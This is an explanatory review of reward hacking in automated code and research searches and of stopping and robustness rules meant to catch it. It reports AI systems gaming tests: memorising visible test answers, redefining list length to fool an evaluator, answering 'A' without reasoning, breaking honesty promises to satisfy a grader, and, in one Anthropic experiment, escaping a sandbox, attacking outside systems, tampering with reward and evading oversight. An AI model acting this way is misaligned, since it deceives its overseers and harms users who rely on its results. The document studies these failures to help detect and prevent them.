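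This case is better described as incomplete testing than as reward hacking. The compiler works on most valid programs, and nothing in it fakes success. This shows that a gap can arise without any exploit. Deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench, where most failures came from unusual inputs and from features that worked separately but not together. In one database task, a program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

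The second premise therefore holds when selection depends only on the visible score, but not when hidden tests or human inspection also influence it. This exception explains some of the contrary evidence.

### Whether honest gains run out first

Most searches progress quickly at first and slowly later. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the study of AlphaEvolve's users, reports that score charts usually show this pattern. If exploits stay as easy to find while real improvements become rarer, exploits will make up a growing share of the gains.

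For example, suppose an edit starts with a 40% chance of raising the score through a genuine improvement, and this chance halves every ten rounds, while the chance of raising it through an exploit stays at 1%. Genuine improvements are 40 times as likely as exploits at the start, but only 2.5 times as likely after 40 rounds. After 100 rounds, exploits are about 26 times as likely as genuine improvements, even though the exploits are no easier to find and no more elaborate than at the start.

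The kernel study covered 43 kernel tasks, with three 100-step runs for each combination of model, task and agent setup. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no hidden one rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. This is the most direct evidence that longer search makes reward hacking more frequent. Zhao and colleagues think that early steps capture most legitimate gains and later steps increasingly favour exploits.

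The rates may overstate the number of exploits. A kernel can become faster without measurably speeding up a training run, because the run spends most of its time on other work. If random variation then makes the run slightly slower, the study counts the kernel as reward hacking. Some of the rise could therefore come from real improvements to kernels that take up little of the training time. Users who wanted faster training would still have wasted the later steps.

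SpecBench gives a weaker version of the same result. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at each search step, for typical runs and for the worst tenth, and it never disappeared. For Codex and Claude Code it started small and increased later, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search continued. The typical gap stayed flatter under autoresearch. More search also improved some programs, so the result does not support stopping every search early.

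There is much less evidence that crude exploits run out. A crude exploit may be available in the first round and remain the best one throughout. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve often began with short exploratory runs, examined the results, and restarted with a modified problem. This would be a poor strategy if exploits appeared only after days of searching. A single edit can introduce an exploit, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so a search need not work through simple tricks first.

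### Whether a search builds on earlier exploits

A search that keeps partial successes can reach elaborate results far more easily. An exploit might need three steps, each with a 1% chance of appearing in any round. If all three must appear in the same edit, the search needs a million rounds on average. If each step raises the score by itself, and the search keeps it before looking for the next, the average is only 300 rounds.

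Whether a search builds up a multi-step exploit depends on whether a partial exploit raises the score. If an exploit needs three steps and the score doesn't rise until all three are present, a search that selects only on the score won't favour programs that contain just the first. A score made up of many separate tests is more likely to reward partial exploits than a single pass or fail. Unfortunately, partial credit also helps legitimate progress. One mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study asked for partial scores because the search was getting no signal about whether it was moving in the right direction.

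The AlphaEvolve study, in which 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months, gives the clearest descriptions of elaborate exploits. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, so an exploit has to work through what a program returns. One program created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it, so an evaluator that checked the length would get a number that did not match the contents.

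The software included a reviewing agent, which checked each experiment for known kinds of reward hacking before the search began. New exploits still emerged during the runs, and users reported that closing the loopholes took considerable effort. The study includes no count of exploits or record of when they appeared, so its accounts are evidence that sophisticated exploits occur but not that longer runs produce more of them.

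The list trick could also have been written in a single edit, without building on earlier ones, because language models are trained on large amounts of code, including many programs that redefine standard operations. Older evolutionary systems changed programs at random, so an elaborate exploit would usually have needed a long series of changes. When a language model makes the edits, an exploit's sophistication may depend more on the model's skill than on the length of the search.

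### What reinforcement learning keeps

An evolutionary search stores its discoveries as programs, which engineers can read and delete, whereas reinforcement learning stores them in a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An exploit that succeeds in one environment can therefore change how the model behaves in others.

*Reward-seeking* is a model's tendency to act on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its outputs. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favours this tendency. It predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough variety can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare.

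Training across many environments can favour a general strategy of working out what the grader wants over habits that each earn reward in only one environment. Suppose each habit starts out 1,000 times more likely than the general strategy, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever earned reward in that round. After 20 rounds in one environment, both the habit and the general strategy have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times more likely. If the 20 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten environments, the general strategy still doubles 20 times, but each habit doubles only twice. The general strategy is then about 260 times more likely than any one habit.

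The same reasoning applies to useful general strategies, such as reading the instructions carefully. The theory explains how reward-seeking could spread, but whether it does in practice depends on how often the grader rewards behaviour its designers did not intend and on what the model tends to do at the start.

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points in a single RL run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developers' intentions, because both behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developers intended. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on separate sets of invented documents, which gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewarded. They then compared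 how the copies behaved.

In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, as a share of cases.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards completion | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
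| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents. However, the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the versions came from one training run.

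This experiment measured a disposition rather than the frequency or sophistication of exploits, but it is still relevant to the fourth premise. Unlike a model that has memorised one trick, a model that tries to work out what the grader rewards can design an exploit for a grader it has never encountered. Højmark and colleagues also found that learning to exploit tests can strengthen this disposition. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

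In a larger experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 of its own training environments that it knew to contain exploitable flaws. The company regarded this as a plausible substitute for a training run without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the trained model left its permitted environment and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward and tried to avoid oversight.

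These behaviours were more harmful than ordinary test exploits and often took many more steps, so this experiment comes closest to showing that training can make exploits more elaborate. But it only compares a model before and after training on flawed environments, and doesn't track how the sophistication of its exploits changed during training. When a test had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaviour, the model appeared well behaved. The researchers found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its behaviour is consistent with strongly pursuing reward in the task at hand.

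An earlier Anthropic study similarly found, in a controlled setting, that simple ways of gaming a specification can in principle develop into more worrying behaviour. In both experiments, researchers deliberately gave the models flaws to exploit. The results support the claim that if training repeatedly rewards exploits, the model may learn something broader than the exploits themselves.

### Evidence that newer models cheat less

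The newest models do not cheat most, so more training and greater capability do not always lead to more exploits. In SpecBench, models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest still had a gap. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones passed many more of the hidden ones.

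Better engineering probably explains much of this. Most failures in SpecBench came from features that did not work together, so a model that is better at designing large programs will have a smaller gap even if it is no less likely to cheat. Users still benefit, because they get a program closer to what they asked for. But a smaller gap is weak evidence of how sophisticated an agent's exploits are, and Codex, one of the stronger agents, produced the memorising compiler.

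A long search can even reduce reward hacking. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let an AI agent rewrite the code of a research agent over eight days. The rewrites changed only the software around the research agent's language model. The system accepted seven of the 99 proposed rewrites. The researchers then tested three versions on GPU kernels, a type of task not used to choose the rewrites. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% in the starting version to 39% in an intermediate version and 32% in the final version. The rate was 39% for an agent that human engineers had developed over two years.

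The test used 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases. The fall of nine cases is encouraging but not conclusive, especially because cases that share a kernel or a training program are not fully independent. The researchers also ran the full eight-day search only a few times and reported these rates for one line of agents.

The design of the search probably explains this. Each agent saw only a visible score while working on a task, but the system accepted a rewrite only if the agent's final solutions did better on hidden data. An agent therefore gained no advantage by exploiting the visible score, so the second premise of the argument did not hold. Among other changes, the final agent had acquired a standing instruction to prefer robust solutions because hidden data would decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues could not establish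 which changes caused the improvement.

Tests of finished models also support this, though less consistently. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. All four were recent models, tested in November. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and notes that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

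The differences between developers are therefore at least as striking as any trend over time. Earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show no steady trend either. The models tested had to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems while following explicit rules. Of the five models whose rates The Decoder gives, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute had tested for cheating attempted it.

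Training methods seem to affect reward hacking more than a model's age does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9%. Zhao and colleagues cite its finding that RL training was associated with a rise from 0.6% to 13.9%. But the models with the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test have also had extensive RL training, so RL doesn't always lead to high rates. Anthropic reports that "biased reasoning" has decreased across its production models, and suspects that better training environments are the reason. It also admits that its pre-release checks missed severe misalignment that later came to light through security incidents.

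All these tests of finished models measure how often the models cheat. A model that rarely cheats could still use elaborate exploits when it does, and the measured rates exclude any exploits that the graders miss.

A low rate of cheating per attempt also gives limited protection in a long search. If each attempt independently had a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be about 27% in 40 attempts and 55% in 100. When a search keeps the highest-scoring attempt, one cheat is enough to produce an exploit if it outscores the honest attempts. Gray Swan's scenarios are complete tasks, not rounds of a search, so its rate does not apply directly. But the calculation shows how long searches can continue to return exploits even when models cheat less often.

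### When longer search makes exploits more elaborate

The search will select an elaborate exploit only if it scores better than a crude one. In the data-cleaning example, a program that recognised all 200 visible tests and returned stored tables would pass every one, so no later version could pass more tests and replace it. The company could run the remaining rounds without getting a more elaborate exploit.

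Scores without an upper limit, such as speed or the size of a mathematical construction, allow more elaborate exploits because a higher-scoring exploit can always replace the current one. A check that blocks crude exploits can also lead to more elaborate ones if the search receives the result and continues, as when developers patch one exploit and the search finds another. In both cases, exploits are most likely to accumulate steps if each step raises the score or if the model can plan several steps at once.

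Evidence from the self-improving research agents suggests that selecting candidates by their hidden test results weakens the effect. This protection may not last indefinitely, because a search that uses hidden scores to choose between many candidates is also optimising those scores. Some candidates will win because of luck or flaws in the hidden tests.

There is reasonable evidence that reward hacking becomes more frequent in long searches guided only by a narrow visible score, but much less evidence that it becomes more sophisticated. None of these studies compared early and late exploits from the same search, so the claim about sophistication depends on the mechanism, a few striking cases and Anthropic's comparison before and after training. Engineers could test it on their own searches by saving the program after every large jump in the score. For each exploit they later found, they could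 record the round in which it appeared, the number of steps it took and the checks it had passed.

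## Performance criteria: good enough, no longer improving, or out of budget

Users can turn three of the reasons for stopping into rules about a search's score and resource use. A *sufficiency threshold* is the score that users decide in advance is good enough. A *futility rule* ends the search when further worthwhile improvement is unlikely. A *budget cap* limits the resources the search may use.

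Suppose a firm has an agent improve a program that reads invoices. The program's accuracy rises from 80% at the start to 95% in round 10 and 97% in round 15, then stays there. A sufficiency threshold of 95% ends the search in round 10. A futility rule that allows five rounds without a gain ends it in round 20. If the only rule is a cap of 40 rounds, the search continues for 25 rounds after the last gain.

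The firm also learns something different in each case. In round 10 it has a usable program but doesn't know whether more search would help. In round 20 it knows this search method has probably found all the improvements it can, although a program stuck at 97% is no use to a firm that needs 99%. Reaching the cap provides no information about the program. A cap of eight rounds, for example, would have ended the search while accuracy was still rising quickly. Most searches still need a cap, because the score may never reach the threshold and a futility rule may never apply.

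### Choosing the sufficiency level

The social scientist Herbert Simon described this way of choosing in the 1950s and called it *satisficing*. He argued that people usually can't compare every option, so they set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it. In the invoice example, stopping at 95% gives up two points of accuracy that five more rounds would have added, but nobody knows in round 10 that those points are available. Stopping early also limits optimisation pressure, which helps when the score may be flawed.

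The level that counts as good enough should depend on how people will use the result. If the firm receives 10,000 invoices a month and its staff can correct 500 by hand, the program needs at least 95% accuracy. A program that reaches 99% would be better, but the firm can already operate at 95%.

The measured score has to be higher than the accuracy the firm needs, because a sample of invoices gives only an estimate. If the firm tests the program on 200 invoices that the search has never used, it should accept at most four errors, a measured accuracy of at least 98%, to be 95% confident that the true accuracy is at least 95%. If it accepted programs that got only 190 of the 200 right, it would often end up with one below the level it needs.

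### The smallest gain worth another round

A futility rule needs a threshold for a worthwhile gain, written ε. This is usually the smallest expected gain that justifies the cost of another round. In the invoice example, each percentage point of accuracy saves 100 corrections a month. If a correction costs $1 and the firm will use the program for a year, a point is worth $1,200. A round that costs $120 is then worthwhile only if it is expected to add at least a tenth of a point, so ε is 0.001.

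*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule based on this kind of conversion. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict how untried candidates would score. The rule stops the search when no untried candidate is expected to improve the result enough to justify the cost of testing it.

The idea comes from a puzzle that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A person can pay to open each of several boxes with unknown prizes, but keeps only the best prize. Suppose a box costs $1 to open and has a 20% chance of containing $10, and is otherwise empty. Someone who already holds $5 has a 20% chance of gaining another $5, so the expected gain is $1, the same as the cost of opening the box. It is worth opening if they hold less than $5, and better to stop if they hold more. The boxes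 in the puzzle are unrelated, but in a real search each result changes the predictions for other candidates, so Xie and colleagues recalculate the values after every test.

When the search also chooses its candidates by one of two matching methods, the rule provably does no worse on average than stopping after the first test, counting both the quality of the result and the cost. The guarantee is modest, but many other combinations of search method and stopping rule failed to meet it in the paper's experiments. In tests that tuned machine-learning models on 35 datasets, the rule was among the best three of seven rules on 21 to 28 datasets, depending on the search method and the price of computing time. In a second benchmark, simpler rules did better on two of three image datasets.

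Some users have a fixed budget but no obvious way to weigh improvement against the budget it uses. Xie and colleagues derive an exchange rate by dividing the total improvement expected from a perfect search by the budget left after the first test. If a user expects an improvement of ten points at most and has 40 hours left, each hour should count as a quarter of a point. On average, the search then stays within budget, provided the statistical model is accurate. The model is often inaccurate early in a search, so in their main experiments the researchers did not allow the search to stop during the first 20 tests.

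### When the remaining gain is smaller than the measurement error

A worthwhile gain can be too small to measure. In *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied searches for the settings that give a machine-learning model the lowest error. These searches minimise error on a limited validation set, but users care about error on future data.

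The paper proves that the true shortfall from the best possible settings is at most twice the largest measurement error, plus however much the score could still improve. If measurements can be wrong by one point and the score could still improve by half a point, the true shortfall is at most 2.5 points. Maximising the score would lower this limit only to two points.

The rule therefore stops the search when the largest plausible remaining gain falls below the standard deviation of the score. A statistical model gives a plausible range for every setting, and the rule calculates the gain as the difference between a pessimistic estimate for the best setting tested and the most optimistic estimate for any setting.

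The second quantity comes from cross-validation. Ten-fold cross-validation trains the model ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the data for testing. The ten results are not independent, because any two runs share most of their training data. If the results have a standard deviation of 2 points, the method used by Makarova and colleagues estimates that the average has a standard deviation of about 0.92 points, compared with 0.63 if the results were independent. The search would then stop once the plausible gain fell below 0.92 points.

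Users without cross-validation can choose a tolerance themselves. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the rule stopped all 200 test runs early, and 41 of them ended further from the best possible score than the tolerance allowed. With a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points, it stopped 112 runs early, and 12 of those missed the tolerance. So about 80% to 90% of the stopped runs ended within the tolerance.

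The common alternative is to stop after a fixed number of rounds without a new best score. In the cross-validation experiments, waiting ten rounds cut the running time by about 84% but raised the test error by roughly 3% to 5%. Waiting 50 rounds cut the time by about half and raised the error by about 2%. Some searches had a lower test error when stopped early than when run to the end of the budget, because the later rounds had fitted the settings to peculiarities of the validation data.

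The rule by Makarova and colleagues is better at protecting quality than at saving resources. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, it often ran until the limit of 200 tests because it doesn't account for the resources each test uses. It suits searches in which tests need few resources and a poor result would have serious consequences.

### Why repeated checks mislead an ordinary test

Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single look at the data. If a medical treatment has no effect, a test at the 5% level will wrongly find one 5% of the time. Repeating the test as data accumulate gives random variation more chances to produce a significant result. If researchers test after each fifth of the data and stop at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%. With ten looks, it is about 19%.

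The same thing happens with a sufficiency threshold. Suppose the invoice program's true accuracy has settled at 94%, and the firm tests it on 200 new invoices each round. The program has a 34% chance of scoring at least 95% in any one round, but an 88% chance of doing so at least once in five rounds. A firm that stops at the first such score will usually accept a program that isn't good enough.

Clinical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades because they have an ethical reason to look early. If a treatment is saving lives, patients in the comparison group should get it too. Sequential tests allow early looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one, which keeps the total false-positive rate at the intended level. A single test usually requires the result to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a single early look at the halfway point, the widely used O'Brien–Fleming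 boundary requires 2.782, which would be exceeded by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on how to report randomised trials, warns that unplanned looks after very few events are likely to occur when the data are at a random extreme.

A strict boundary limits false positives, but the trials that cross it still tend to exaggerate the benefit. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 that did not, covering the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If the longer trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the trials that stopped early would typically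 report a cut of 43%.

The exaggeration was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. After accounting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found no significant difference in exaggeration between trials with and without a formal stopping rule.

Several statisticians objected to this comparison. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that trials stop early because their results look good, so grouping them by whether they stopped early guarantees a difference between the groups. In the same exchange of letters, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that the proper correction is to average all the trials of a treatment, including those that stopped early. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that the early-stopped trials still looked too favourable against that average, with a ratio of 0.85.

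Early stopping may cause little bias when results are averaged over every trial of a treatment. But someone who sees only one trial, and sees it because it stopped early, should expect its result to be better than the treatment's true effect. The user of an automated search is usually in this position.

Liu and Garrison (2022) support this view in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*. They simulated a million trials with known true effects and examined the 47,174 that crossed the O'Brien–Fleming boundary halfway through. The true benefit was typically about two-thirds of the observed one. Stricter boundaries reduced this overestimate only slightly, while more events reduced it a lot. Fewer than 1% of the trials that stopped had tested a harmful treatment, so the direction of the observed effect was nearly always right.

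A search's score when it stops is therefore a poor estimate of the result's quality. Users should measure the chosen result again on data that was not used in the decision to stop, and rely on the new figure.

### A detector for self-improving systems

Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, apply sequential testing to systems that repeatedly rewrite a language model's prompts or written instructions. In each round, the system proposes a new version, runs it on a fixed set of tasks, and keeps it if it scores higher than the current one. Their sequential test uses only these results, so users can add it without changing the system.

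The calculation starts with the difference X between the two versions on each task, which is +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the current version succeeds, and 0 if both have the same result. These paired results contain information that the score curve lacks, because the system's score stays flat after it rejects a proposal, whether the proposal was nearly as good as the current version or far worse.

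The detector then treats the question as a bet. Imagine a gambler who bets that proposals no longer bring an average gain of at least ε per task. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each task multiplies it by

1 + λ(ε − X)

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the possible results are:

| Effect of the new version on a task | X | Wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
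| Fixes it | +1 | 0.604 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 1.004 |
| Breaks it | −1 | 1.404 |

One fixed task cancels the winnings from about 126 unchanged ones. If proposals still gain at least ε on average, the bet is at best fair, so the gambler's wealth does not grow on average. The probability that that wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however often anyone checks, which solves the problem of repeated looks.

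The detector raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. If the proposals stop changing anything, wealth after m unchanged tasks is 1.004^m, which first exceeds 20 at m = 751. With 200 tasks per round, wealth is about 11 after three rounds and 24 after four, so the alarm comes in the fourth round.

This delay depends heavily on ε. With ε = 0.001, the value in the invoice example, an alarm would take 7,491 unchanged tasks, or 38 rounds of 200. A firm with 200 tests and a budget of 40 rounds would detect the end of such small gains too late to save much money. It would have to add tests or accept a larger ε.

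A gambler who started in the first round would also lose heavily while the system was still improving. If the first round fixes ten tasks out of 200 and changes no others, that gambler needs more than 1,000 unchanged tasks to get back to a wealth of 1. The detector therefore starts a new gambler every round and tracks the richest one. Here, the gambler who starts in round 2 triggers the alarm in round 5.

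These restarts weaken the guarantee because each new gambler adds another chance of a false alarm. Yin and colleagues prove only that, if proposals remain worthwhile, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ rounds. With δ = 0.05, that minimum is 20 rounds, half of a 40-round budget, so the setting does not limit the risk of stopping wrongly to 5%. To keep the risk over 40 rounds below 5%, a user could divide 0.05 by 40, which raises the alarm level from 20 to 800. With the fixed bet above, an alarm would then take 1,675 unchanged tasks and come in the ninth round.

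After an alarm, the detector returns the version that was current just before the wealthiest gambler started. That gambler probably started when useful improvement ended, since an earlier start would include losses and a later one would miss winnings. In the example with ten fixed tasks, the detector returns the version from round 1. Any later changes that the system accepted probably scored higher by luck.

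### What the detector achieved

Yin and colleagues tested the detector mainly with SkillOpt, a system that edits a document of instructions for a language model. They used a bet that adapts to earlier results instead of a fixed one. The table gives their results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on two question-answering benchmarks, SearchQA and OfficeQA, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes. The last two columns give accuracy on questions that the search never used.

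| Benchmark | Full budget | Alarm | Tokens saved | Full run | Version returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 40 rounds | Round 4 | 91.6% | 82.00% | 82.43% |
| GSM8K | 40 rounds | Round 4 | 89.8% | 98.20% | 97.40% |
| OfficeQA | 16 rounds | Round 8 | 48.4% | 33.72% | 32.56% |

On SearchQA, the detector returned the version from round 1, so the other 39 rounds of the full run brought no measurable benefit. The savings are large enough to matter even if early stopping lowers accuracy slightly, as it probably does on GSM8K. No single comparison there was conclusive, but the returned version scored 0.8 to 1.6 points lower than the full run's choice with all three language models tested. The OfficeQA result is much less certain, since the data are compatible with a loss of almost nine points.

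A detector that always stopped early would also save tokens, so Yin and colleagues looked for a case where stopping early would be wrong. On SpreadsheetBench, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11, and the detector raised no alarm.

On LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, the system made one real improvement early on and little progress after that. In round 16 it accepted an instruction to answer "A" without any reasoning, which raised the score because "A" was the correct answer unusually often. The detector had already triggered in round 8 and returned the version from round 1, so a user would never have received the exploit.

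This was partly luck, because the detector reacted to the lack of progress, not the exploit. If the same instruction had appeared in round 3, the detector would have counted the score jump as a large improvement, and the gamblers would have lost most of their wealth.

The detector may also react too strongly to one bad proposal. With the fixed bet of 0.4, an edit that breaks seven of 200 tests and leaves the other results unchanged triggers an alarm in a single round. Code edits often break many tests at once, even when the next edit would have worked. Anyone using the method with a coding agent should probably leave out versions that crash, or require the alarm to persist for several rounds.

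### Stopping too soon

Some research agents instead stop too early, long before the budget runs out. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The agent tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. It still did this when a paragraph added to the prompt encouraged it to borrow mechanisms from other fields.

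The researchers then moved the decision to stop outside the agent. A separate program monitored the run, used a second language model to judge whether the agent had met the agreed conditions, and could restart the agent if it had reported that it was finished. In one run, the program kept the agent from stopping at a candidate whose score was within noise of the starting model's. In another, it made the agent try more combinations, but the starting model was still the best.

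That second result is useful even though nothing improved, because it gave users better grounds for believing that no easy improvement existed. But Srinivasan and Paragiri describe individual runs and don't measure how often the outside program leads to a better result. Their work mainly supports the rule that a search shouldn't end just because the agent reports that it is finished.

Other systems let an AI controller choose between more options than continuing or stopping. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, built a controller called BRED. Its language model reads the best solution so far and a log of earlier rounds, then chooses whether to start a new line of work, extend the best solution with a new mechanism, refine it without adding a mechanism, or stop.

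Fixed rules in the code limit these choices. Until the last 30% of the rounds, the controller can't stop if the best solution improved in either of the previous two rounds. If three extensions in a row bring no progress and the controller chooses another extension, the code replaces that choice with a new line of work. In the last 30% of the rounds, the controller can only refine or stop.

BRED's runs show that a search can still improve after its score stalls. On a forecasting task, none of the candidates in the first three rounds beat the starting error of 0.438. The controller then chose a different kind of solution and cut the error to 0.423 in round 4 and 0.417 by round 7. In an image-classification run, four rounds passed without progress before refinements raised accuracy from 83.9% to 84.6%. A futility rule that stopped a search after three unproductive rounds would have ended the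 first run before it found any improvement and the second before its last gain.

The detector by Yin and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it relies on the assumption that worthwhile improvement does not return once it ends. That is reasonable while a system keeps making the same kind of change, but a new approach can restart progress. It is therefore better to change direction after a first alarm, if the budget allows, and to end the search only when new directions have also failed.

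The controller stopped for reasons similar to those in the formal rules. It ended the forecasting run in round 9 because gains had stopped and the result already beat the best published approach it had identified. It ended a search for a model that detects depression from speech after three refinements had each changed the score by less than 0.003. When the researchers reran that model with five new random seeds, the scores had a spread of about 0.017, so the last changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The repeat runs also gave a fairer estimate than the original score, which was the best of 44 candidates.

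Wang and colleagues also varied how much of the history the controller could read:

| History available to the controller | Forecasting error | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4299 | 83.71% |
| Last round only | 0.4244 | 84.01% |
| Best solution and full log | 0.4172 | 84.63% |

Results on both tasks improved with more history. Without it, the forecasting search repeated some directions and made no progress after round 4. But the comparison covers only two tasks and gives only the best result for each setting. It also doesn't separate the decision to stop from the choice of what to try next, so it is weak evidence that language models can stop a search at the right time.

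### Why a stalled score may still be wrong

All these rules depend on the score that the search optimises, so they can detect when that score stops improving, but not when true performance starts to fall.

Suppose a coding agent's sixth edit stores the answers to all 200 visible tests and raises the pass rate from 75% to 100%. That score meets any sufficiency threshold, so a search that uses one stops immediately and returns the exploit. The detector by Yin and colleagues registers the jump as rapid progress. No later edit can improve on a perfect score, so the detector raises an alarm by round 10 and returns the version from round 6, which contains the stored answers.

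A rule based on measurement error has the same limitation. Makarova and colleagues estimate the error from how much the score varies between repeated tests, and an exploit that works in every test adds no variation. Finding such an exploit requires a different kind of measurement, such as tests the agent could not have memorised.

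## Robustness criteria: tests a high score must survive

A *robustness criterion* is a condition on how a search obtained its score and on whether the score holds when measured differently. For example, users might accept a program only if the agent did not edit the test files and the pass rate drops by no more than five percentage points on tests the search never used.

High average performance does not meet such a condition by itself, since a program can pass all 200 visible tests by storing the answers. Statistical significance doesn't help either, because it only accounts for chance. Passing all 200 tests would put the true pass rate above 98.5% with 95% confidence only if the tests were a fresh random sample, and here the agent built the program around them.

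The missing evidence has to come from outside the search. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. It proves that the complete training record, including every answer, every mark and the model's internal probabilities, gives a monitor no advantage in detecting exploits if the monitor has no other information about which answers are correct. Engineers can get outside evidence from hidden tests, a second evaluator, altered tasks, or an audit of the best candidates.

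### A ceiling on the gap

The simplest criterion sets a ceiling on the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates, high enough to allow for chance. Suppose a program would pass 90% of an unlimited supply of tests, and engineers draw 200 visible and 200 hidden tests from that supply. The gap then has a standard error of three percentage points, so it exceeds five points by chance about 5% of the time. A five-point ceiling would catch about 95% of programs whose true pass rates are 95% on visible tests and 85% on hidden ones. With only 50 hidden tests, the same ceiling would wrongly reject the 90% program about one time in seven.

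Hidden tests are sometimes harder than visible ones, as in SpecBench, so the starting program may already have a gap between its visible and hidden scores. In that case, engineers should limit how much the gap grows during the search. They should also set a minimum hidden score, because a program that passes 60% of the visible tests and 58% of the hidden ones has a small gap but isn't much use.

Another way to quantify this test is to calculate how much of an improvement carries over to new tasks. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harmony Harness* for searches that rewrite a harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model). The model had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects so that the software worked and a known attack failed. The search used 30 tasks, and the researchers held back 30 more with the same kinds of crash and 30 with different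 kinds.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the methods compared, uses an agent that rewrites its own code. It raised the share of secure solutions by 20 points on the search tasks but did not raise it on either held-out set. Several of its programs had hardcoded the patterns of the search tasks. One assumed that every fault was a read beyond the end of a buffer, reached through the code that decodes UTF-8 text. Another contained a series of fixes that only made sense if the software was writing outside its memory. The search kept these programs because their assumptions were right often enough on the 30 search tasks.

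Yu and colleagues' own method gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 on the unfamiliar ones, so it kept 55% of its improvement. It treated security as a separate objective instead of combining it with functionality in a single reward. Security still guided the search, but the researchers judged the final result on tasks that neither the proposing model nor the selection rule could access. They found no hardcoding in their own runs, which they credit to a step that replaces benchmark-specific details with general mechanisms. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because they tested the step on six tasks and it led to only one more being solved. The held-out sets are also small, so the 20-point gain represents only six tasks.

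They also describe a search with a looser rule. It could read the grader's raw error messages, and it accepted any change that did not lower the functional pass rate. It reached 100% for both functionality and security on the search tasks, but when the researchers inspected the winning harness's output, they found that the code was not secure.

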